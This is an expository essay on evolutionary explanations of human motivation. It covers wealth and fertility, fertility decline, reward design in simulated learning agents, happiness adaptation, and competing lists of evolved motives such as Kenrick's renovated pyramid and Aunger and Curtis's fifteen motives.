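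Pooling different groups can also hide a link between wealth and fertility. Suppose that in the countryside poor people average five children and rich people six, while in the city the poor average two and the rich three. The rich have more children in both places, but if 90 per cent of them live in the city and 90 per cent of the poor live in the countryside, the rich average 3.3 children overall and the poor 4.7. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* (2014) found something like this among women past childbearing age, whose fitness was lowest in urban areas but increased with wealth in every region.

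But pooling can't explain every case. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that, in a group of Chilean mothers, those of higher socioeconomic position had fewer children, even after adjusting for region. Many studies of populations that depend on markets find either no link or a negative link between wealth and fertility.

In places where rich men have more children, the pattern fits behavioural ecology, but it fits the rival view about as well. A man who wants status for its own sake, and attracts a wife because he has it, will have more children than a man who stays single. Turke and Betzig (1985) studied the 446 people of Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll where wealth and status went with more children. They concluded from observation and interviews that the islanders valued resources and positions of wealth and status, and sought them whenever they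 could. This conclusion about what the islanders wanted doesn't refer to descendants.

We can tell the two views apart only where gaining status and leaving descendants require different choices. They did in twentieth-century Sweden, where people on average had the small families that went with status. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrial societies are unlikely to be maximising their fitness, which is partly why they preferred to study smaller societies. The claim that people everywhere act as if maximising fitness therefore looks false, but the more modest claim that people adjust family size to the resources children need and how much children benefit from investment has held up well.

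### Why people stopped having large families

If people aren't maximising descendants, we still need to know why birth rates fell when they did. The simplest explanation is contraception. Selection gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for the babies that resulted, which was enough to sustain reproduction without a desire for the right number of babies. When contraception let people have sex without having babies, they had fewer. In *Why Do Women Have More Children Than They Want*, McAllister, Gurven and colleagues studied the Tsimane of Bolivia, who do little to limit births. Many Tsimane women have larger families than they consider ideal, which suggests that high fertility needn't reflect a wish for many children.

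Birth rates in Europe began to fall in the nineteenth century, long before the pill. Couples must have had some reason to limit their families with the cruder methods available to them.

Kaplan thinks this happened because education had begun to raise earnings. On his view, people evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance family size against them, because until recently wealth and status led to more surviving children. In a modern economy, parents can keep spending money to improve a child's prospects almost without limit. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue that people now have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness. This explains the Swedish results well, including why small families benefited the well off more.

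Turke suggests instead that women may judge whether they can raise another baby by how many relatives are around to help. A prosperous woman who lives far from her family could then feel less able to raise another child than a woman with little money and three aunts next door. Tooby and Cosmides find this idea promising, though they disagree with Turke about much else.

Other researchers think that people largely copy each other. On this cultural-evolution view, a slight bias in whom people listen to can, over many rounds of copying, change what a whole population considers normal. Relatives tend to encourage each other to have children more than friends and colleagues do. When people leave their villages for schools and offices, they hear less from relatives, and over time a smaller family comes to seem normal. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* separates the origin of low fertility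 from its spread and its persistence, which is useful because copying could explain the spread even if it didn't start the decline.

These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should find |
|---|---|
| People maximise fitness | Richer people have more descendants in the long run, and small families pay off eventually |
| Contraception | Births fall when reliable methods arrive, whatever education is worth |
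| Investment in children | Births fall most where schooling raises earnings most |
| Missing relatives | Among women with the same income, those with more kin nearby have more children |
| Copying | Family size follows that of friends and colleagues, even among people who gain nothing from having fewer children |

The evidence so far doesn't favour one of the last four explanations over the others. Women's fertility correlates with that of other women in their social networks, as the copying explanation predicts, but women also choose friends who are like them. How much parents expect to invest in each child also matters. More than one explanation can apply at once. An office worker might delay having a baby because her colleagues delayed, and they might have delayed because of school costs.

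All four also fit the view that people act on old adaptations. Copying successful people, for instance, was probably a good way to learn how to hunt or cook. If today's successful people spent their twenties studying instead of raising children, the same tendency will lower fertility.

Selection is still going on. *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* models what happens if some genes incline people to have larger families even in modern conditions. In the model, those genes spread and the birth rate eventually rises again because people who want few children leave few descendants, not because anyone adjusts their behaviour to maximise fitness.

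### What doesn't follow about motives

"Organisms are adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers," write Cosmides and Tooby (1995) in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*. Some people conclude from evolution that every motive is secretly a desire to spread one's genes, even when a man gives blood or adopts a child. Cosmides and Tooby trace this mistake to confusing the process of selection with the minds it produced.

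Pigden's test for hidden desires also applies here. A man with a secret desire to spread his genes should be inclined to do other things he thinks would spread them. He should be delighted to hear that a fertility clinic needs donors, and dismayed to learn that his wife is on the pill. Most men don't react in either of these ways. A few may, and they do have the desire that proponents of the theory attribute to everyone.

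It also doesn't follow that people are selfish. Biologists speak of an individual's "fitness interests", meaning the outcomes that would best spread certain genes. Cosmides and Tooby warn against confusing these with self-interest, which depends on what a person values. A mother who gives her own dinner to her hungry son may be serving her fitness interests, but she isn't being selfish, because what she wants is for him to eat. Nor does she have a single set of fitness interests. Different genes in her body can spread best under different conditions, so an outcome that is ideal for some of them may be bad for others.

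Finally, a goal isn't good just because it evolved. Tooby and Cosmides think that sexual jealousy is an adaptation, and that it can give someone who discovers a partner's infidelity the goal of injuring or murdering the rival. If they are right, that explains why the person wants to do this but doesn't excuse them. Parental love presumably evolved too, and is no worse for it. To decide which of these to encourage, we have to look at how each affects people.

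A couple who stop at two children when they could have raised six are behaving maladaptively in the biologist's sense, because they will probably have fewer descendants. But they may still have the family they wanted, and good reasons for wanting it.

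## Why would selection build drives and feelings instead of one aim?

People have hunger, lust, curiosity and pride instead of the single aim of leaving descendants. This is puzzling, because anyone who had that aim and was good at achieving it would have left more descendants than everyone else. Tooby and Cosmides point out that nobody can see an action's effect on fitness when deciding whether to take it. Computer scientists and economists have built models that make this explanation more precise and predict which motives selection should favour.

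### Learning from births alone

Suppose a girl chooses what to eat three times a day from the age of five, and has her first child at nineteen. By then she has made 3 × 365 × 14 = 15,330 choices about food. If giving birth were the only thing she found rewarding, she would have just one reward from which to learn about all those choices. She couldn't tell the berries that nourished her from the ones that did nothing. Having four more children would add only four more rewards, while she made thousands more choices about food.

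People have to learn from experience which foods are useful where they live, and someone who valued only descendants would have too few of them to learn from. Valuing certain nutrients for themselves makes this learning easier. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) credit this argument to the economist Arthur Robson in *Information, evolution and utility*.

A girl's senses give her feedback all day, but she can't tell from a sweet taste how many grandchildren she will have. *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may be able to turn such sensory information into reward signals that the individual generates for itself. If she enjoys ripe fruit, she finds out within seconds whether she chose well, but this feedback is accurate only if sweet foods tended to be nourishing for her ancestors.

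### A reward that differs from fitness

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer decides what earns reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward would be best if the program's life as a whole were going to receive a separate score, its fitness. They call the answer the optimal reward function:

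r\* = argmax over r of E[F(h(r, e))]

- r is a reward function, a rule that gives each state the agent can be in a number.
- e is an environment, drawn at random from those the agent might be born into.
- h(r, e) is the history of the agent's whole life in e while it learns from r.
- F is the fitness function, which scores that history.
- E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life.

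Many agents live whole lives under each reward function, and the best reward function is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness. The agents learn only from r.

In one simulation, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained 1 point of fitness for each step on which it had just eaten. Drinking added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and the table shows the best one.

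| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most because the agent was hungry nearly all the time. Thirst had no direct effect on fitness, but it made a hungry agent worse off by 0.04. Many reward functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of them penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because when not being thirsty was too rewarding, agents kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

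In a second simulation, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less beside a half-open box than anywhere else. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which psychologists would call play, and were ready to eat when food appeared. Agents whose reward tracked only fitness had to start learning at that point.

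Singh and colleagues think the reward function captures what is true in every environment, such as that water helps, while learning captures what differs between environments, such as which corner the water is in.

These results depend on the agent's limits as a learner. With unlimited time to explore, an agent rewarded only for eating would also learn that it needs to drink. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe a well-chosen reward as partly making up for limited computing power. The researchers also tried every reward function in a set they had chosen, so they found which of those selection would favour, not whether mutation and selection would produce it. The simulations help to explain why an animal would have a drive to drink, but not why thirst feels like anything, since nobody supposes that a reward of −0.05 felt unpleasant to the agent.

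### Inherited evaluations

Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function themselves. Ackley and Littman had earlier used a simulation to test whether creatures could learn with only natural selection as feedback (*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, 1992).

Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe how it worked. The creatures moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places, and each had two neural networks. An evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was, and an action network chose its next move. Genes set the evaluation network for life, but only the starting state of the action network. At each step:

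1. The creature rated its situation.
2. It compared this rating with the one from the step before.
3. It used the difference to adjust its action network, much as an animal might use a reward prediction error.
4. The adjusted action network chose the next move.

A creature born rating predators as good would learn to approach them and get eaten. Creatures that ate enough could reproduce, and their offspring inherited their genes with some mutations. Evaluations that helped creatures survive and reproduce could therefore spread without anyone specifying what counted as good.

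Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest on average before dying out. Those that learned without evolving lasted almost as long, and those that evolved without learning died out much sooner. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the value of learning than for the extra value of letting selection shape what the creatures learned from.

In early generations, nearly all the creatures had similar genes for rating food as good, while their genes for inborn behaviour varied. Later it was the other way round. The creatures were now born approaching food, so it mattered less whether they rated it highly. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps a population alive until selection produces an inborn version of what its members used to learn. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect. If the interpretation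 is right, selection preserves an inherited goal only while creatures still have something to learn from it.

### Why people value food for itself

Samuelson and Swinkels show that someone who knew all the relevant causes and odds would do best with the single aim of maximising her expected number of descendants. On their account, selection made people value food and sex for their own sake because people misjudge what these things lead to.

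In their model, a person can accept or refuse an option, such as eating some food that is risky to get. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and she values it at 1. She may also put a value y on eating itself. She eats if

y + (her estimate of the chance of success if she eats) > (her estimate if she doesn't)

Suppose she always judges the first chance correctly, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she doesn't eat, her chance is always 1/3, but she has no idea of this, and her estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Call her estimate of the advantage of eating δ. Among all the occasions on which she makes a given estimate, the true advantage averages

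1/6 + δ/2

When she thinks the options are equally good, δ is 0, but eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The options are equal on average only when δ is −1/3, so she should be undecided there, and she will be if y = 1/3.

For example, suppose she puts her chances at 0.5 with the food and 0.7 without it. When y is 0, she mistakenly goes hungry. When y is 1/3, her total for eating is 0.83, so she eats. Liking food sometimes misleads her, as when her chances are 0.2 with the food and she puts them at 0.4 without it. But on these figures, the liking raises her overall chance of success from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. Knowing that her true chance without the food is 1/3 would raise it to about 55.6 per cent.

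The best value of y depends on her mistakes, not on how important food is. If she estimated both chances correctly, the best y would be 0 even if she would die without eating. Samuelson and Swinkels infer that people needn't value courtship for itself if they like sex and know what leads to it. Mistakes matter in close cases, where a small push changes what she does, so her average mistake doesn't determine the best y. In another of their examples, a person's estimates are right on average for both options, but selection still favours a dislike of one of them because she goes wrong in the close cases.

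Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust desires more easily than it can correct beliefs. Mutations can easily make someone like carrots a little more, and those who like them the right amount will do best. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does for the body would take far more trial and error. Samuelson and Swinkels represent this limit by assuming that a person uses the same rule to turn every kind of evidence into an estimate.

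The argument depends heavily on that assumption. In the example, a woman who overestimated her chances with food by 1/3 would make the same choices as one who liked food, and the model excludes her only because she would need a special rule for food. So the model doesn't show that selection had to work on desires, and a motivational cognitivist could say that selection gave people favourable judgements about food. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that a single rule is unrealistic, but their broader point that people can't have a separate, accurate rule for every situation is hard to deny.

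### Temptation and fear

Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain temptation. A hunter probably has good information about whether today's hunt is dangerous. He is a poor judge of whether he can safely skip a meal, because he can learn little from years of plenty about whether a famine is coming. If he liked steak enough never to refuse one in front of him, he would also go on hunts he should avoid. He would do better if he liked steak moderately and also felt bad about leaving one that he could see and smell.

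In one of their examples, the best push towards eating for a hunter is 1/8 when food is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in front of him. Selection can produce both by making eating worth 1/8 to him and leaving food he can see worth −1/4. Someone with these feelings could sensibly keep cashews in the cupboard even if he knew he would resist them on the table, because resisting would be unpleasant. On this view, temptation would have been useful to the hunter too, so it isn't only a sign that modern surroundings differ from ancestral ones.

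They treat fear in a similar way. Suppose each crossing of a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the traveller notices nothing. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous each time, but the eater nearly always survives, learns that it is poisonous and stops eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe keeps crossing it, and his chance of surviving 1,000 crossings is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. People should therefore be most afraid of dangers they can't safely learn about, and their fear shouldn't go away just because someone tells them that this swamp has no snakes.

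This is an attractive explanation of why far more people fear snakes than mushrooms, but Samuelson and Swinkels start from familiar facts and look for a model that fits them. A stricter test would be to take dangers nobody has asked people about, work out how much warning each one gives, and predict which ones frighten people most.

### Why happiness fades

People get used to a pay rise, and they mind what their neighbours earn. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain both by treating happiness as a way to measure which option is best. A 2005 draft of the article assumes that a brain can only be so happy or unhappy, and that a person can't tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them is too similar.

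Suppose a gatherer's happiness can range only from 0 to 1, and she can't detect differences smaller than 0.05. One tree has 50 pieces of fruit and another has 54. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 with 200 pieces, the difference in happiness between the trees is 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02, so she can't tell which is better. If it rises evenly from 0 at 40 pieces to 1 at 60, the difference is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, which she can detect. But if the trees have 150 and 154 pieces next season, both give her a happiness of 1 on the narrower scale, and she can't tell which is better unless the scale moves up.

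In Rayo and Becker's own model, the harvest also depends on luck. The best happiness function is then a single step. She is fully happy if she gets at least as much as she could expect from choosing well, and not happy at all if she gets less. (If very high and very low happiness had a physical cost, the step would become a smooth slope.) What she could expect depends on everything that helps to predict her harvest, including her own past harvests and what other people are getting. In one version, the benchmark is

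her last harvest + the change in her neighbours' average harvest

| Season | Her harvest | Neighbours' average | Benchmark | Harvest minus benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | – | – |
| 2 | 55 | 70 | 50 + 10 = 60 | −5 |
| 3 | 55 | 70 | 55 + 0 = 55 | 0 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 | 55 − 20 = 35 | +20 |

In season 2 she has more fruit than before but is unhappy, because her neighbours' harvests rose by more than hers. Their larger gains suggest that it was a good season and she chose badly. In season 3 nothing changes except that she has got used to her neighbours' success. In season 4 she is happy with the same 55 pieces, because everyone else did worse. Comparing her harvest with theirs is useful because it removes the effect of the weather they share.

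An odd consequence is that a person who always chooses as well as possible is happy or unhappy only because of luck. On average she is no happier in rich years than in poor ones.

If a big harvest now raises her benchmark later, a clever gatherer could hold back this season to enjoy next season more. Rayo and Becker reply that people may not realise how quickly they adapt, or that the benchmark may depend on what she could have gathered, in which case holding back wouldn't lower it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that selection may have made the happiness people expect, which guides their choices, differ from the happiness they later feel. Someone who wrongly thinks a promotion will make her happy for years will work hard for it. This would explain why people expect stronger emotions than they end up having.

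There are other explanations of the same facts. Getting used to things might protect people from extreme emotions, and people might care about relative success because it helped their ancestors attract mates. Rayo and Becker accept that both could also be true. Their most distinctive prediction is that people with a given income now should be happier if their neighbours were already rich last year than if those neighbours have only just become rich. They suggest that this could help explain the results of happiness surveys, but they haven't tested it.

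In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) make the much stronger claim that selection shaped all human emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that maximise relative reproductive success. These models don't require that. Some emotions could be by-products of others, and a model in which happiness helps people choose doesn't show that happiness has no other effects.

### Reflexes, drives and goals

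An animal could act on reflexes and habits without ever representing an outcome as something to bring about. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Armin Schulz have asked why some lineages came to represent goals when these might seem to be enough.

One possible reason is that drives and feelings reduce the number of separate responses an animal needs to have built in. An animal that notices ten features of its situation, each present or absent, can be in 1,024 (2^10) different situations, and with only reflexes it might need a separate response for each. An animal that represents what it wants and what its actions lead to can work out many of those responses when it needs them. It can also change more easily. If a food makes it ill, it can value that food less and avoid it everywhere, as Dickinson and Balleine's rats did with their pellets. An animal with only reflexes has to change every response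 that ended in eating the food.

But working things out takes time and a brain that uses a lot of energy, and a reflex is better when the right response rarely varies. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the less a person's information helps her judge whether an action is wise, the more strongly selection should bias her towards what usually worked. They give the example of blinking, which people can stop only for a few seconds. Ackley and Littman's creatures evolved to approach food from birth, which also suggests that goals become less useful where the world stays the same. Goals should be most useful to animals whose surroundings change too fast for selection to keep up, but slowly enough for an individual to learn about them.

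In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev tried to watch motivation evolve in simulated agents. The agents lived in a row of 900 cells where grass sometimes grew. They started with simple instincts to eat grass, mate with neighbours and jump away when crowded. Some populations could also evolve to use two internal signals, one for food and one for mating, that depended on an agent's energy. At a fifth of the standard energy, the food signal was 0.8 and the mating signal was 0.4. At four fifths, they were 0.2 and 1.

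All the populations died out when grass was scarce and survived when it was plentiful, though those with the signals grew larger. At levels in between, only the population with the signals survived. Its agents had evolved to stop mating when low on energy. Agents without the signals tried to mate whenever they saw a neighbour, and each attempt used 20 times as much energy as resting.

The result shows how useful a drive can be, but Burtsev and colleagues go too far in calling the behaviour purposeful. Their agents had reflexes that switched on and off according to their energy level, but they didn't represent food as an outcome or expect anything from their actions. The comparison was also uneven, because only one group could detect its own energy, which unsurprisingly helped. To show why goals evolve, researchers would need to compare agents that respond directly to information with agents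 that use the same information to predict and value outcomes.

### Does evolution explain where reward comes from?

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that all these accounts leave the origin of reward unexplained. Standard reinforcement learning takes reward as given. Homeostatic theories derive it from how far the body is from set points, such as a normal temperature, but rely on evolution to explain the set points. Singh and colleagues rely on evolution directly. Evolution needs creatures that already maintain and copy themselves, so Hamidi and Deacon say it can't explain where those creatures came from.

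Hamidi and Deacon think the explanation has to end in physics, with something that keeps itself going when it would otherwise run down. Their model is a simple virus-like system that combines two chemical processes. In one, molecules help make more of each other, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone would soon use up what it needs. When the two are combined, the container holds the reacting molecules in place and the reactions supply material to repair it. They suggest this is the simplest thing that can succeed or fail on its own behalf.

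Hamidi and Deacon are right that natural selection doesn't explain how the first reproducing things arose. But Singh and colleagues were asking why a creature would find water rewarding when only food adds to its fitness, and they can answer that without explaining the origin of life. Hamidi and Deacon describe their account as necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency, and say they haven't shown how such a process would work in a brain.

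Their argument that some needs are limits to stay within, rather than quantities to maximise, bears more directly on whether one aim could be enough. Suppose that a day's foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 4 in 1,000 chance of death, that hiding brings no food and no risk, and that the animal must keep its average risk to 2 in 1,000 or less. It should forage on half its days. Now suppose it instead maximises a single score, food minus k times the risk in thousandths. Foraging scores 10 − 4k and hiding scores 0. If k is below 2.5, the animal should forage every day, and if k is above 2.5, it should never forage. If k is exactly 2.5, every mixture scores the same. No value of k makes foraging on half its days better than every alternative.

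This does limit what a single score can do when the animal's state never changes. But animals get hungry, and if foraging scores higher than hiding when an animal is hungry and lower when it is full, the animal could forage on alternate days while always choosing the higher score. Hamidi and Deacon allow that a single reward can take account of such changes in state, but they insist that a limit on average risk is different. We would have to study how animals trade food against danger to find out whether they respond to limits of that kind or just have drives that rise and fall.

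## Which goals did selection give people, and how is that tested?

If selection gave people many drives and feelings instead of one aim, it should be possible to list them. Psychologists have tried for more than a century. A list from 1923 has 44 needs, while a well-known one by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan has three. In 2013 Robert Aunger and Valerie Curtis compared 20 of the best-known lists and found only five motives on most of them: affiliation, curiosity, self-assertion, sex and nurture. About a third of the motives appeared on just one list.

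Most of the lists of human goals are based on what people do or what they say about themselves. Evolutionary psychologists hope to get a less arbitrary list by starting from the problems our ancestors faced.

### A new top for Maslow's pyramid

In 1943 Abraham Maslow arranged human needs in a hierarchy, usually drawn as a pyramid. Physiological needs such as hunger are at the bottom, followed by safety, love, esteem and finally self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's creative potential. Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010), in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, keep the pyramid but ask of each need what it did for ancestors' survival or reproduction. Their version has seven levels, from the bottom up:

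- physiological needs
- self-protection
- affiliation
- status
- finding a mate
- keeping a mate
- parenting

Maslow grouped sexual desire with hunger, but Kenrick and colleagues separate the two because sexual desire starts in adolescence and solves a different problem. They put parenting at the top because it develops last in life, not because it is the noblest motive or always the strongest. The earlier motives stay active. A salmon puts all its energy into breeding once and then dies, but a human parent still has to eat and get on with the neighbours. Which motive comes first depends on the situation. Someone discussing a promotion over lunch with her boss will stop thinking about it if she finds a scorpion on her leg.

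Kenrick and colleagues removed self-actualisation from the pyramid. They suggest that a musician's urge to make music is either a by-product of other abilities, such as imagining the person one could become, or another route to status and mates. Peterson and Park (2010), in *What Happened to Self-Actualization?*, replied that it may be premature to reduce self-actualisation to those needs. Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010), in *Pyramid Power*, answered for Kenrick's team with two conditions for including a motive. It must have had a clear link to reproduction over a substantial part of human evolution, and there must be a strong case that it matters to people everywhere. They think self-actualisation fails both. They also consider it likely, though not established, that self-actualisation appeals mainly to people in modern Western societies.

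### Fifteen motives from eight needs

Aunger and Curtis derive their list in three steps:

1. They set aside reflexes, such as ducking, and long-term plans, such as saving for retirement. A motive aims at something a person can achieve in a fairly short bout of activity, such as a full stomach.
2. They ask how an animal can improve its chances of surviving and reproducing. It can look after its body and breed, improve its surroundings and relationships, or improve its own skills and knowledge. This gives them eight needs.
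3. They ask what problems each need poses for humans in particular. For example, harm to the body can come from outside, as with predators, or from inside, as with parasites, so the need to avoid harm produces two motives, fear and disgust.

The other thirteen motives are lust, hunger, comfort, attracting partners, love, nurture, hoarding, creating a better habitat, affiliation, status, justice, curiosity and play. Several are named after feelings, but Aunger and Curtis don't think the feelings cause the behaviour. They think a motive can direct what someone does before she feels anything, so they reject the felt-emotion claim.

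They leave anger off the list and call it a tactic, because people use it to serve several motives, such as protecting a child or punishing a cheat. Tooby and Cosmides, by contrast, treat anger as an evolved program for bargaining. The two pairs could agree about everything that happens when a man shouts at a thief and still disagree about whether anger counts as a motive.

Aunger and Curtis say their list of motives fits earlier lists and existing evolutionary theory. But they reclassify most of the motives they leave out as tactics, moods, values or plans, which makes a good fit easier. And since they used evolutionary theory to derive the list, its agreement with that theory isn't independent evidence.

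### Why the lists differ in length

| Topic | Kenrick and colleagues | Aunger and Curtis |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and partners | Finding a mate, keeping a mate | Lust, attracting partners, love |
| Danger and disease | Self-protection | Fear, disgust |
| Children and relatives | Parenting | Nurture |
| Possessions and surroundings | No separate motive | Hoarding, creating |
| Learning | No separate motive | Curiosity, play |
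| Punishing cheats | No separate motive | Justice |

Some of these differences are about facts. If people will pay to punish a cheat who has done them no harm, and not only to gain status, then Kenrick's pyramid leaves out a motive. But many depend on what counts as a separate motive. Schaller and colleagues exclude the desire for meaning because making sense of the world helps a person satisfy every other need. Aunger and Curtis include curiosity for much the same reason, since they count getting better at satisfying the other needs as a need in itself.

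Counting the problems that ancestors faced doesn't settle how many motives people have, because the problems can be divided in different ways. Avoiding injury could be one problem or three (avoiding snakes, falls and hostile strangers), and Kenrick's team later treated disease avoidance as separate from self-protection. Counting mechanisms in the brain would be less arbitrary, but Aunger and Curtis expect the mechanisms for different motives to overlap, so a neuroscientist might not find fifteen distinct ones even if Aunger and Curtis are right about the fifteen motives. There may be no single correct number of motives, but a list is useful if it leads to good predictions.

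### What people say matters most

Kenrick and his colleagues have also asked people about their priorities. The main study is *Family Matters*, which Ko, Pick and colleagues published in 2020 and corrected in a *Corrigendum* (2021) after finding coding errors in the data from Spain. The figures here are the corrected ones.

The researchers began with 3,214 adults who had ranked ten goals by importance. The goal most often ranked last was finding a new partner, while keeping a partner and caring for family ranked highest. But most participants were women who already had a partner or children, their average age was 47, and all had shown an interest in life coaching. So the researchers also used other samples, including 7,296 people in 27 countries, with an average age of 24.

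These people had filled in a questionnaire with six statements for each of eleven kinds of motive, such as "Caring for family members is important to me". In all 27 countries, people rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new one. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far ratings for care for family (parents, siblings and other relatives) exceeded those for mate seeking.

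| Sample | Gap |
|---|---|
| 1,560 people recruited online | 1.78 |
| 7,296 people in 27 countries | 1.62 |
| 497 American students | 1.52 |
| 5,177 single people from several samples | 1.03 |

These gaps are large. By comparison, men in the 27 countries scored only 0.24 higher than women on mate seeking. Single people are the most important comparison, since having a partner may itself lead people to rate finding one as unimportant. Single people rated mate seeking much higher than people with partners did, but they still put family first.

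*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) extended the data to 15,915 people, some of whom answered during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Family still matters* (2022) analysed this larger project and found that people continued to put family above mating, and even above avoiding disease. Concern for one's own children was higher during the pandemic, and interest in status and new partners was lower. However, the two waves surveyed different people, and the second group was about four years older on average, which might explain some of the change.

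The samples weren't representative of their countries. Researchers recruited people who were easy to reach, including many students, and some national groups were small, such as the 84 people from Russia in the first wave.

The wording of the questions is also a problem. Most of the statements about family are about what is important to the person, but one about mating is "I spend a lot of time thinking about ways to meet possible dating partners". A lonely man could want a partner very much and still disagree with that statement. People may also exaggerate their devotion to their families because it sounds good. Ko and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that the answers were anonymous, that ranking goals gave the same result as rating statements, and that people readily admit to thinking about sex. They suggest that future studies should also measure behaviour.

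Ko and colleagues think people can report what preoccupies them, such as status, but not the ultimate explanation for it. So even honest answers wouldn't show that selection produced these motives. Each society could instead teach its members to put family first, since every society has to raise children. The questionnaire also has no section on motives such as justice or curiosity, so we don't know where people would have ranked them.

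### Objections to reasoning from past problems

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues would divide an animal into traits, make up a story about what each trait was for, and make up another if the first one failed. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over when a dome rests on arches. The spaces hold fine mosaics, but the arches weren't built to make room for them.

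Evolutionary psychologists accept that by-products are common. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, say there are indefinitely many. They argue only that complex organisation that does a job well needs an explanation, and that selection is the only known process that could produce it. They are right, but this doesn't tell us whether a particular motive is organised that way. To find out, researchers have to make predictions that could fail.

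Researchers have tested whether pregnancy sickness protects the fetus from poisons and infection. If it does, it should be worst while the organs are forming, and it should put women off the foods most likely to be harmful. Kenrick and colleagues report that both are true, that the main triggers are bitter vegetables and meat, and that women who have the sickness are less likely to miscarry. Testing predictions in this way is much better than making up an explanation afterwards. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a healthy pregnancy might produce hormones that cause nausea as a side effect, which would also explain the lower rate of miscarriage.

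Another objection is that we know too little about the past. The philosopher David Buller argues that the problems our ancestors faced depended partly on their own psychology, which left no fossils. For example, what a man had to do to attract a partner depended on what women wanted. The philosopher Subrena Smith argued in 2020 that evolutionary psychologists have to show that a mechanism in people today descends from one in their ancestors, and that selection favoured the ancestral one for doing the same job. She thinks they have no way to do this.

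Evolutionary psychologists can reply that some facts about the past are certain. Our ancestors all had mothers, could catch diseases, and found at least one mate. These facts make a general motive such as avoiding infection plausible, but a more specific claim, such as that people evolved to hoard, depends on details that are harder to establish. Researchers can also compare species to study motives that humans share with other mammals, as they do with hearts and eyes. Smith's objection is therefore strongest against motives supposed to be uniquely human, such as Aunger and Curtis's justice motive.

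Buller also doubts that the mind consists largely of evolved modules. Part of this dispute is about what "module" means. Jerry Fodor used the word for a system largely sealed off from information elsewhere in the mind. Tooby and colleagues mean only a system that evolved to do a particular job, whether or not it is sealed off, and they accept that the mind may also have some general-purpose processes. This makes their claim easier to believe, but evidence that a system does a job isn't enough to show that it evolved to do it.

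The last objection is that people may learn their goals from each other. Some Native American peoples prepare corn with alkali, which makes it more nourishing. They do it because they like the taste, without knowing the chemistry. A researcher who noticed only that the practice was useful might wrongly conclude that people evolved a motive to treat corn with alkali. More likely, people who liked the taste passed on the recipe.

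Tooby and colleagues reply that a mind with no built-in content would have too many possibilities to consider, so learning needs evolved guidance. This is a good argument against a blank slate, but a few evolved preferences and a tendency to copy successful people might be enough to produce many of the goals on these lists. They also complain that scientists treat general learning as the default and demand more evidence for anything specialised. Their request that both kinds of explanation meet the same standards is fair, but it means that specialised motives can't be the default either.

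### A strong case and a weak one

A claim that a motive evolved is well supported if it correctly predicts something that rival explanations don't, if the motive appears in very different cultures, and if we know something about the mechanism. The study of siblings by Lieberman and colleagues provides good evidence of the first kind, because family teaching alone would hardly explain how the two cues to kinship interacted.

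The aversion to food that has made one ill is a strong example. If selection shaped this learning to prevent poisoning, an animal should link its illness to whatever it uses to recognise food. A general ability to associate things should instead lead it to link the illness to whatever it noticed about the food. Rats look for food in the dark by smell and taste, while quail search by day and eat many seeds with little scent. Kenrick and colleagues describe an experiment in which both became ill after eating unfamiliar food. The rats learned to avoid its taste, and the quail more readily learned to avoid its appearance. John Garcia and Robert Koelling had found that rats given electric shocks learned to avoid lights and noises instead, which suggests that rats do not simply notice tastes more.

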